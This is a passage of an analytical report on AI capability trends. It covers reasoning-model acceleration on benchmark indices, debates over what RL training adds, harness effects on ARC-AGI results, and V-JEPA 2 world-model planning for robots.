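A jump of 0.6 to 1.8 years is far below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity. The range is also too narrow, because o1-mini's score is uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for it is 133.0 to 138.0, which would put the jump between about 0.1 and 2.2 years.

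DeepSeek's models allow a cleaner comparison, because R1 and DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, share the same base model. V3 scored 133.1 on the index, and R1 scored 139.7 less than a month later. The 90% intervals for the two scores do not overlap. The 6.6-point gain, the same size as o1-mini's, came from different training after pretraining rather than from a larger network.

No such jump appears on longer practical tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. As METR (2026) stresses, this is not how long the AI can work unattended, and AI systems usually finish much faster than people. On METR's original tasks, mainly from software and research, the horizon was 19 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 22 minutes for o1-preview,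 the other version of o1 released that September. That gain equals about 49 days of progress at METR's long-run rate of one doubling every 196 days, but the two models were released 84 days apart. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, reached 30 minutes in October. R1's horizon was 27 minutes and V3's was 18. These figures have wide error margins, but they suggest that the early reasoning models jumped ahead mainly on questions with short, checkable answers.

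So o1 was a modest step change on a broad index of benchmarks, but there was no step change on METR's tasks. Some of the gain on the index came from letting the models write much more before answering, which costs more per question.

### Whether progress also became faster

A lasting change in the rate of progress matters more than a one-time jump equal to about a year of progress. Epoch AI fitted separate trend lines to record-setting reasoning models, up to June 2026, and record-setting non-reasoning models, up to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The reasoning models gained 14 points a year, and the non-reasoning models gained 6.

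On the day o1 was released, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the older line at 132.6. That gap of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the older rate of 6 points a year. By June 2026 the reasoning line had reached 162, while the older line would have reached about 144 if it had continued. That gap of 18 points equals almost three years of progress at the older rate. Most of the lead therefore came from faster progress after o1's release, assuming the older trend would have continued at the same rate.

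An earlier analysis by Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend and found that the yearly gain rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points, an acceleration of roughly 90%. The 90% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 1.3 to 3.1, so the true change could be anything from a 30% increase to a tripling. Epoch found a smaller acceleration, about 40%, in METR's time horizons.

METR (2026) has since added longer tasks and estimated the horizons again. The time that the horizon takes to double depends heavily on the starting date, and somewhat on which tasks METR includes:

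| Period | Doubling time, original tasks (95% interval) | Doubling time, revised tasks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days (none given) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days (none given) | 89 days (none given) |

A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows about 3.6-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold. The faster rate is based on only a few models, and the estimates for individual models are imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. METR had measured how long people take on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. In March 2026, a correction by METR lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, which would lengthen the recent doubling times somewhat.

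The speed-up may also be narrower than the headline figures imply. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight possible trend curves on four measures. It found strong evidence of acceleration in the ECI, METR's horizons and an index of mathematics tests, but none in WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup that RL training has not focused on. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch could have missed a change. The three measures that accelerated draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. We would expect this pattern if RLVR caused the speed-up, and it gives little reason to assume that progress also sped up in law, management or writing.

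### Whether RL caused the change

Epoch fitted a single line that bends where progress accelerates, and the bend falls on April 8, 2024, five months before o1 appeared. The 90% interval for that date, March 2023 to August 19, 2024, also ends before o1 appeared. Taken at face value, this means something other than o1 started the acceleration.

But a continuous line cannot jump, even if it bends. If o1 raised both the level and the rate at once, the best-fitting bend would come too early, because the line would need time to climb to the new level. Epoch's two separate lines show how early it could come. They are 4.7 points apart on the day of o1's release and their slopes differ by about 8 points a year, so the reasoning line, extended backwards, meets the other in February 2024. A bend in early 2024 is therefore compatible with a change that began in September 2024. In the 2026 report, separate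 lines for reasoning and older models predicted later scores best across the three measures that accelerated, though several smooth accelerating curves did nearly as well. Epoch AI has also acknowledged that a real acceleration may be more gradual than a model with one break allows.

LLMs without long reasoning also seem to have improved faster in 2024, which suggests that RL was not the only cause of the faster progress. The highest score among these models rose by only 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4, from 126.2 to 126.5, and then by 11.1 points over the following year, to GPT-4.5. Some of that gain came before o1, since the record was already rising at about 11 points a year between February and June 2024. Measured against that pace, o1-mini was only about four months ahead of trend. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points, so the flat year may be partly an artefact.

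Epoch does not claim to have isolated the cause. Over the same few months, developers increased their use of RL, had models write out their reasoning, and used more computing power on each answer. The comparison of V3 and R1 shows that the difference in their training can produce a gain as large as o1-mini's. But it does not explain why later models kept improving faster, since those models also had larger budgets, better data and new tools.

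### New abilities or better use of old ones

More RL could greatly improve language models if it teaches them to solve problems that were previously beyond them. But if it only makes them more likely to produce answers they could already produce, the base model limits how much RL can improve them.

The usual test gives the base model and the RL-trained model many attempts at each problem. A score called pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. With invented numbers for two problems, it is easy to see how RL could raise the score for one attempt and lower it for a thousand:

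| Chance of success | Base model, 1 attempt | After RL, 1 attempt | Base model, 1,000 attempts | After RL, 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 10% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Problem B | 1% | 0.01% | 100% | 10% |
| Average | 5.5% | 30% | 100% | 55% |

Here RL has made a common kind of success much more common and has almost eliminated a rare one.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that RL-trained models beat their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning when each model had one attempt, but that the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. The models were small, mostly with 7 to 32 billion weights. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the largest base model led its RL-trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. One RL-trained model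 started nearly 30% ahead of its base model on AIME but eventually fell behind. The base models also assigned a fairly high probability to the reasoning that the RL-trained models produced, which suggests that this reasoning did not originate with RL.

Lucky guesses could explain some of this. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of being right at least once. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On AIME, the base model had at least one sound line of reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge, and the RL-trained model for four of six. The pattern also held on coding problems, where the tests are nearly impossible to pass by guessing. Guessing does not seem to be the main explanation, although six problems is a very small sample.

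*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion using a stricter test, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the final answer are right. RL improved results on this test at every number of attempts. If this is right, many of the correct answers that base models reach only after many attempts would come from faulty reasoning. This seriously challenges the idea of a ceiling, but the result depends on judging the reasoning correctly, which is much harder than checking a final answer.

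Other research suggests that whether RL widens the range of problems a model can solve depends on the task and the training. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) finds that current methods mostly preserve the base model's range and seldom widen it. It also cites a rival view that this limit appears only in subjects that pretraining covered thoroughly, and that RL can add a good deal in others. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) reviews evidence that RL can narrow a model's range and evidence that it can occasionally produce solutions outside that range. It explains both with a two-stage account of how training moves probability between answers.

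Much of the apparent ceiling comes from the training loop. A model gets no reward on problems it never solves, so ordinary RLVR can't learn from the problems that would extend the model's range. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, which sets the order and difficulty of the training problems, can take a model past its base model's limit. AlphaProof uses the same idea when it trains on easier variants of a hard problem. If this works at scale, the ceiling is a limit of one way of running RL rather than of RL in general.

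The distinction can matter less than it seems to someone using the model without a verifier, who needs the first answer to be right. Yue and colleagues also found that the RL-trained models' success rate on one attempt remained far below the base models' success rate with 256 attempts. So even if the base model does set a ceiling, RL can still improve first-attempt success a great deal before reaching it. The ceiling would matter to a forecaster later, once RL had closed most of that gap, because further progress would then depend on better base models or different training.

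None of these experiments settles what happens in the largest models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the base versions of their leading systems, so outsiders cannot run the comparison. Those companies also use far more RL than the academic groups did. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and suggest that more RL, or RL in which a model acts over many steps, might do better.

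### How far RL can scale

The philosopher Toby Ord, who writes about AI and computing power, argues that RL extracts far less information from each unit of computing than pretraining does, and expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. DeepSeek's figures illustrate the difference in information. R1-Zero's training used 512 answers in each of 10,400 steps, or 5.3 million answers. Marking an answer right or wrong provides at most one bit of information, so all the marks together amount to less than 0.7 megabytes, even though a single answer could run to more than 32,000 tokens (pieces of text). V3's pretraining, by contrast, used 14.8 trillion tokens, and the network was trained to predict each one.

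Pretraining had probably already supplied most of what the model needed, which would explain how so little information could raise its AIME score by 62 percentage points. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper gives the same explanation. The base model's pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so the model could already generate plausible solutions for RL to select from. But information per answer is a poor measure of value, since marking a model's own answer wrong may improve the model more than training it on another page of text.

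Budgets set a separate limit. At first, RL was a small part of the cost of training, so a developer could multiply spending on it without raising the total much. In its notes on individual models, Epoch AI estimated that the RL behind o3 used about 10% as much computing power as its pretraining. For Grok 4, which xAI released three months later, a launch slide implied that RL used as much computing power as pretraining, though Epoch thought the true figure was probably lower.

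Suppose pretraining uses 1 unit of computing power and does not change. Raising RL from 0.1 to 1 unit increases the total from 1.1 to 2, or 1.8-fold. The next tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 2 to 11, or 5.5-fold. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. At that pace, the first tenfold increase takes about five months and the next about fifteen. If each tenfold increase in RL brings a similar gain in capability, the gains from RL will arrive about a third as often once RL accounts for most of the computing power.

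This argument assumes developers keep using RL the same way. They could get more from the same computing power with better problems, more efficient algorithms or partial credit for unfinished work, none of which the calculation includes. They also need more tasks that a program can check quickly, and they may run out of these before they run out of computing power.

The slowdown had not appeared by the middle of 2026. In Epoch AI's data, a straight line fits the scores of the record-setting reasoning models from September 2024 to June 2026, and the last of them, Claude Fable 5, is half a point above the line. The line reaches 170 if extended to January 1, 2027, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176 for the next record-setting model. Several records in a row below that range during 2027 would be good evidence that the gains from RL were fading and that nothing had replaced them.

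## Tools, memory and symbolic software built around a language model

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, but a developer can also leave the weights alone and improve the harness, the software around the model. Improving the harness costs far less than training and can make a model already on sale more capable. The harness also brings ordinary rule-following programs into the system, which is why Gary Marcus counts the best coding agents as a success for neurosymbolic AI.

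### One task, step by step

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, makes a convenient example. Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press keys, click on cells or undo a move, depending on the game, and has to work out both the rules and the goal by experiment. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that plays these games with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Its loop runs as follows:

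| Step | Neural network or ordinary software |
|---|---|
| Write the current board to a text file and add it to a log of the whole game | Software |
| Call the model with instructions and the location of the log | Software |
| Decide what to find out, and write a search command or a Python script to do it | Neural network |
| Run the script and return its output | Software |
| Read the output, revise the theory of the game, and write another script if needed | Neural network |
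| Choose a series of moves and write them to a file | Neural network |
| Check that the moves have the right form, play them, log the results and start again | Software |

The model's weights stay the same throughout. The log and any files the model has written preserve what it learns about a game, so it can use evidence from a failed plan when making the next one.

The scripts make the two kinds of step harder to tell apart, because each is a Python program, and so symbolic software, that a neural network wrote moments before it ran. Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts over 25 games. In a similar harness called PRO-LONG, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra built a small library of programs for a maze game with guards, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It began with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another that modelled the guards' patrols. A fourth compared its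 predictions with what happened on the board.

### Marcus's claim and two replies

Marcus argues that Claude Code is better than earlier systems because it is neurosymbolic, meaning that it combines neural networks with symbolic AI, not because of scaling. He puts Code Interpreter, a tool that lets a model run programs, in the same category because a model that calls code leaves an important part of the work to symbolic AI. Marcus has advocated this combination for 25 years and regards Claude Code as a vindication. On spending, he concludes that adding some symbolic AI can achieve much more than scaling alone.

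A robotics experiment at Tufts University offers some numerical evidence for Marcus's case. The robots had to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of pieces one at a time. Marcus reports that a neural network joined to a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time with three blocks, compared with 34% for the best purely neural model. With four blocks, which were new to it, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time, while the neural models always failed. The hybrid also used about a hundredth of the energy. Marcus acknowledges that its makers built it for this task, whereas he wants a general system that can work out which structure each problem needs.

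One reply to Marcus is that calling a tool makes a system a hybrid only in a weak sense. An accountant who uses a spreadsheet relies on symbolic software, but the spreadsheet does not explain why the accountant is good at the job. Some of the software in the table above keeps records and passes messages, which any computer system needs. The rest carries out exact calculations that a neural network might get wrong, and only this second kind supports Marcus's view that LLMs lack something that symbolic AI supplies. The number of if-then branches in Claude Code's source does not show how much either kind contributes to its performance.

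Another reply draws on *The Bitter Lesson*, in which Richard Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computing power prove most effective in the end, by a large margin. Researchers keep building their own knowledge into their systems because it helps in the short term. But as the cost of computing falls, a general method that uses much more of it eventually does better. On this view, a harness full of hand-written strategies is a temporary aid that a better-trained model will make unnecessary.

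The bitter lesson is compatible with using symbols, however, because the general methods Sutton had in mind were both search and learning, as Michael Nielsen stresses in his notes on the essay. A maze-solving program that a model writes for itself is a search, and no person put knowledge of mazes into it. The lesson also doesn't clearly favour LLMs, because they learn from what people have written. Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually from their own experience "rather than from us", according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

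Marcus and Sutton would therefore expect different results from a few experiments. One would test a weak model and a strong model, each with and without the same hand-built harness. If symbolic parts supply something neural networks inherently lack, the harness should keep helping as models improve. If Sutton is right, it should help stronger models less. Another experiment would apply a harness to tasks its designers never saw, where general symbolic machinery should still help but task-specific strategies should not. It also matters who writes the symbolic parts. If models write their own, Marcus is right that symbols are useful and Sutton is right that people need not supply them.

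### How much a harness adds

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit for such additions, the "compute-equivalent gain", which is the increase in training compute that would improve performance by the same amount. For example, if each doubling of training compute added 4 points to a benchmark score and giving the model a web browser added 10, the browser would be worth two and a half doublings, or about 5.7 times the compute.

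Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved models more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some improved them more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a fivefold increase takes about 14 months and a twentyfold increase about 26 months. Progress equal to these gains would take less time than that, because algorithms improve as well. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and their estimates describe the models of 2023. Developers have since trained some of the techniques into the models themselves, so adding these gains to the ability of a 2026 model would count some of them twice.

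Newer studies compare harnesses in percentage points and seem to disagree about how much the harness matters. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports a statistical analysis of eight models and four harnesses across many benchmarks, in which the gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times as large as the gap between the best and worst harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) points to much larger harness effects on a short version of SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in the SWE-Agent harness but 34% in HAL Generalist. GPT-5 scored 46% in SWE-Agent and 12% in HAL Generalist.

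Both findings can be true. The Harbor analysis estimates one average effect for each harness, so a harness that helps one model or benchmark and hampers another will look unimportant. SWE-Agent was made for software engineering, unlike HAL Generalist. The 34-point gap between them shows how much an unsuitable harness can lower a score, not how much a good one improves on an adequate one. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, by Vats and Golev, compared three open-source coding harnesses and found that success rates for the same model differed by no more than 8 points. The number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40, so the choice of harness affected cost much more than success.

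Evidence on whether stronger models depend less on their harness is mixed. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks, and its findings depend on the pass mark. When success required a score of at least 0.8, better models' results varied less between harnesses, with a correlation of −0.73. When success required full marks, the correlation was +0.16, which is indistinguishable from no relationship with only ten models. This may be because strong models can reach a decent answer in almost any harness but still need good tools to get every detail right.

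Small differences in score between harnesses may not come from the harnesses themselves. Anthropic ran the same model in the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, and changed only the computing resources available to each task. Success rates rose as resources increased, mainly because fewer runs crashed.

### Program search, small networks and orchestrated systems on ARC-AGI

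The earlier ARC-AGI tests give the longest record of hand-built structure competing with learning. Chollet designed them to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

In 2020, a purely symbolic program won the first public competition on ARC-AGI-1 with a score of about 20%. It tried combinations of hand-written grid operations until one fitted the examples. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), this approach dominated for the next three years. In 2024, teams reached 53.5% by briefly training neural networks on each puzzle's examples before answering it. Learning had overtaken hand-written operations, as Sutton would have predicted, though the new methods still involved a form of search.

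ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format and harder puzzles. By the start of February 2026, systems of several kinds had attempted it:

| System | Approach | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | Small network that revises its own answer | 2% | $1.68 |
| NVARC | Small language model trained further on each puzzle | 24% | $0.20 |
| GPT-5.2 at its "X-High" setting | Single reasoning model | 52.9% | $1.90 |
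| Poetiq | Gemini 3 Pro in a refinement loop | 54.0% | $30.57 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Single reasoning model | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Johan Land | 29 attempts by three models, with judges | 72.9% | $38.99 |

NVARC's score is from the competition's private puzzles, and the other scores are from a "semi-private" set that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) attracted attention because its makers reported a score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1 with only 27 million weights. They attributed this to a brain-inspired design in which a slow planning module guides a fast one. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* put the score at 32% on hidden puzzles. It also tested the makers' explanation by replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, which came within about 5 points of HRM. Running the network in a loop, so that it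 could revise its answer, mattered much more. One revision raised the score by 13 points, and allowing eight rounds doubled it. A later network with only 7 million weights, the Tiny Recursive Model, reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2 using the same general idea. However, HRM can only attempt puzzles whose examples were in its training data, so it is far from a general reasoner.

The company Poetiq put a similar loop around Gemini 3 Pro, a commercial LLM. The model proposes a solution, gets feedback and tries again. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that this raised the model's score from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. The paper describes such refinement loops as the main theme of the year's progress.

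Land (2026), an independent researcher, did better by generating more varied attempts. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* describes a system in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 make up to 29 attempts at each puzzle. Eight attempts use text, ten use a picture of the grids, and eleven write a program to produce the answer. Three further copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the attempts, including the reasoning, and each nominates two answers. A simple points system turns the nominations into the two guesses the rules allow.

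The system uses judges because the models often give the same wrong answer on the hardest puzzles. In Land's analysis of the public puzzles, the judges chose the correct answer for seven more of the 167 test grids than a majority vote would have. That gain is useful, but most of the system's performance came from having varied attempts to choose from.

Little of the system is symbolic AI in Marcus's sense. Ordinary software sends out the prompts, runs the programs and adds up the points, but LLMs propose the rules and choose among them. For the official test, Land could not use the tool that let models run a program, see the result and correct it. The system scored 72.9%, against 76.1% on the public puzzles with that tool, though he lists other possible reasons for the difference. He also found that telling the models how to reason made the results worse, which fits Sutton's warning about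 building in human knowledge.

Land's lead was 18.7 points when ARC Prize announced the result on February 3, 2026. Single models passed his score within days, and more did over the following months. The lead lasted about two months from December 15, when he submitted the system. Land had expected this, predicting that his method would also raise the scores of stronger models but that the gap between the combined system and its best single component would narrow.

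Training on similar puzzles may have given the models an advantage that Land's method did not provide. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used ARC's correct number-to-colour code, though the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper treats this as evidence that models had trained on a great deal of ARC-like material, deliberately or not. If so, part of the rise in single-model scores reflects practice. Learning would still have replaced hand-built structure, but general ability would have risen less than the scores suggest.

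Developers also build techniques from harnesses into the models themselves. The ARC Prize Foundation points out that chain-of-thought, in which an LLM writes out its steps, began as an outside technique for prompting GPT-3. OpenAI developed the idea internally and then released it as o1. A single model that overtakes an orchestrated system may therefore be doing something similar internally, which outsiders often cannot check.

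### What the two harnesses gave GPT-6 Astra

On ARC-AGI-3, a system earns credit for completing levels in few moves. Its score on a level is the number of moves a typical successful human player needed divided by the number the system used, with the result squared. A system that takes twice as many moves as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%.

Conventional software was ahead of LLMs on ARC-AGI-3 before the benchmark's full release in March 2026. In *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) describe a program that learned nothing and only kept a map of the states it had reached and the moves it had yet to try. On six preview games, it solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels, far more than agents based on leading LLMs. At the full release, the best LLM scored 0.5%.

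Specialised harnesses could already greatly raise scores on particular games. On one game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on another the model scored 0% with and without it. ARC Prize had let the designers of such harnesses see three of the games, and their results on those did not carry over to the rest. ARC Prize concluded that scores achieved with a handcrafted harness reflect the designers' intelligence as well as the model's, and excluded such harnesses from its official scores.

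In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* pointed out that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of deleting old moves, used "compaction", in which the system summarises a long history and continues. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as much.

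ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compacts long histories, using features that OpenAI designed. The scores on the semi-private games depended on how much reasoning effort ARC Prize requested:

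| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely quoted figures of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best results in each harness, and they came at different effort settings. The gap is 36 points when both harnesses run at maximum effort and 45 points when both run at high effort. The adapter's best run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

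These results show that Astra could play the games at least as efficiently as typical people if it could keep its train of thought. With the adapter and at maximum effort, it needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The adapter contained no rules, strategies or puzzle-solving programs, so it seems to have removed an obstacle rather than supplied a missing skill. The gap is therefore poor evidence for Marcus's view. Unlike in the PRO-LONG trials, ARC Prize did not describe giving Astra a place to run code in either of these tests, though a company can use tools behind its own interface without outsiders knowing.

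ARC Prize added both features at once, so we can't tell from the gap which of them mattered. The bottom row of the table makes this harder to guess, because the model gained 61 points with reasoning effort set to none, when it should have had little reasoning to preserve. The gap also doesn't mean that the harness accounts for most of Astra's advantage over earlier models. Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, published by The Next Web, explains that those scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. When both could keep their reasoning, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games and Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private ones, which are harder. The better model accounted for at least about 55 points in each comparison.

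ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should manage with the Standard harness and decide for itself what to write down. It called Astra "a noticeable step-function change" but did not claim it was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The change can't be converted into years of progress, because the benchmark was only six months old and had no long trend to compare with. The scoring also exaggerates improvement because it squares efficiency, so a model that halves its moves can quadruple its score.

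Symbols contributed to Astra's success, but Astra produced them itself. It wrote notes in its own shorthand, similar to computer code, to record the positions of objects, the rules and the planned order of moves. Marcus can fairly say that the model did better by manipulating symbols. But his argument for spending on symbolic AI instead of scaling depends on people having to add what the networks lack, and nobody had to design Astra's notation.

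### Models that build their own harnesses

If models could also design and improve the software around them, known as a harness, gains from better harnesses would no longer depend on human engineers. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) tested this on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Each model received a minimal set of files and wrote a complete harness for itself. It played five games through that harness, studied the record and revised the code, then repeated the cycle once. The researchers tested every version on 20 other games that the model could not learn from. They repeated the experiment 27 times with models from seven families.

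The two revisions raised the average score on the five practice games by 8.4 points, but on the other 20 by only 2.8, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 7.4. Fifteen of the 27 harnesses improved and twelve got worse. The models could have kept the existing version at any stage, but they rewrote at least 84 lines every time. Choosing whichever version did best on the practice games would have raised the average gain on the other 20 from 2.8 to 4.5 points, although Lehmann and Vahdati devised that rule after seeing the results.

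The harnesses that models built also show how the value of human design changes with the model:

| Model | Harness it built itself | Comparison harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 40% on average | 100% in a harness developed with human guidance |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93% to 98% | 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, which only preserves its reasoning |

Human guidance appears to have added about 60 points to Opus 5's score. Astra scored close to the maximum without a specialised harness, which left little room for human design to help. We would expect this shift if Sutton's argument is right, and it happened between two models released within months of each other.

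The comparison has two weaknesses. Opus 5 reached 100% in a harness whose developers used the public games to choose its design, and the Duke results show that such designs can fail badly on unfamiliar games. Also, Astra's 99.9% comes from the semi-private games, while the other figures come from public ones. A better experiment would run both models in the same human-designed harness, on games that neither the designers nor the models had seen. The games would also have to be hard enough that Astra could not reach the maximum score unaided, so that the harness had room to improve it.

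## World models and systems that keep learning after training

A better harness helps a model use what it learned in training, but it doesn't change the training. Several researchers think the training is the problem. Yann LeCun believes that a system trained mainly on text cannot learn how the physical world behaves. David Silver and Richard Sutton want agents to learn from their own experience instead of from human writing. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the main gap is that a model stops learning once people start using it.

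### What JEPA encodes and predicts

"World model" means different things to different developers. Fei-Fei Li, who founded the company World Labs, divides world models into renderers, which produce convincing pictures; simulators, which reproduce the physical structure of a scene; and planners, which work out what a robot should do. LeCun wants a planner. He uses "world model" for something that enables an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions", according to *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* (O'Brien, 2026). Google's Genie 3 is closest to a renderer. World Labs has written that its own video model and Genie 3 show only "what a viewer would see, not what is", as Transformer reports.

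His 2022 design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A model that predicts video pixel by pixel has to guess the position of every leaf on a tree, which is mostly unpredictable and seldom matters. A JEPA avoids this by predicting embeddings, which are sets of numbers that represent an image or clip. An encoder produces the embeddings, and a predictor estimates one from another. In training, the predictor receives the embedding of a clip with parts missing and predicts the embeddings of those parts. Unpredictable details only add to the error, so training tends to drop them from the embeddings and keep predictable features, such as the path of a moving object.

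The encoder could reduce the error to zero by producing the same numbers for every clip, but the embeddings would then be useless. Researchers call this collapse, and every JEPA needs some way to prevent it. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025 while LeCun still worked there, compares each prediction with the output of a second, slowly changing copy of the encoder.

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of training. The first used more than a million hours of internet video and about a million images to train an encoder with up to a billion weights. The second froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with 300 million weights, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. Seven numbers describe each of the arm's actions as changes in the gripper's position, orientation and opening. The new predictor estimates the embedding of the next frame from the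 current frame, the state of the arm and a proposed action.

### Planning toward a picture of the goal

To give the robot a task, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result, and the encoder turns it into an embedding, z<sub>goal</sub>. For any series of actions a, the predictor gives the embedding P(a) that those actions should lead to. The planner then looks for the actions that minimise

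E(a) = |P(a) − z<sub>goal</sub>|

which is the total difference between the predicted outcome and the goal. It samples candidate actions at random, keeps those with the lowest E, samples new ones near them, and repeats this several times. The robot carries out only the first action of the best plan. The camera then takes a new picture, and planning starts again. At no point does the robot receive a reward or a demonstration of the task.

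Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training video. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns by imitating recorded robot movements. Each figure below is an average over ten trials in each laboratory.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 with planning |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
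| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

V-JEPA 2's lead on picking and placing is too large to be luck, but the individual success rates are imprecise. Thirteen successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate from about 41% to 85%. Oddly, the robot also succeeded more often at placing the box than at grasping it, even though placing a box requires grasping it first.

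A second comparison supports LeCun's case against predicting pixels. Planning with Cosmos, a video-generating model, took four minutes per action, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds even though it considered ten times as many candidate actions. Cosmos completed no pick-and-place tasks, while V-JEPA 2 completed 80% of those with a cup and 50% of those with a box. However, Assran and colleagues believed they were the first to report using Cosmos to control a robot, so another team might get better results with it.

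The system depended heavily on human help. The researchers tried different camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. They also broke the pick-and-place tasks into steps by supplying two intermediate pictures, one of the robot holding the object and one of the object near its destination. The planner in the Cosmos comparison looked only one action ahead. Looking further is difficult because prediction errors build up and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. With ten options at each step, there are 100,000 five-step plans and 10 billion ten-step plans. In January 2026, *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* described the performance of such planners as "promising yet still limited".

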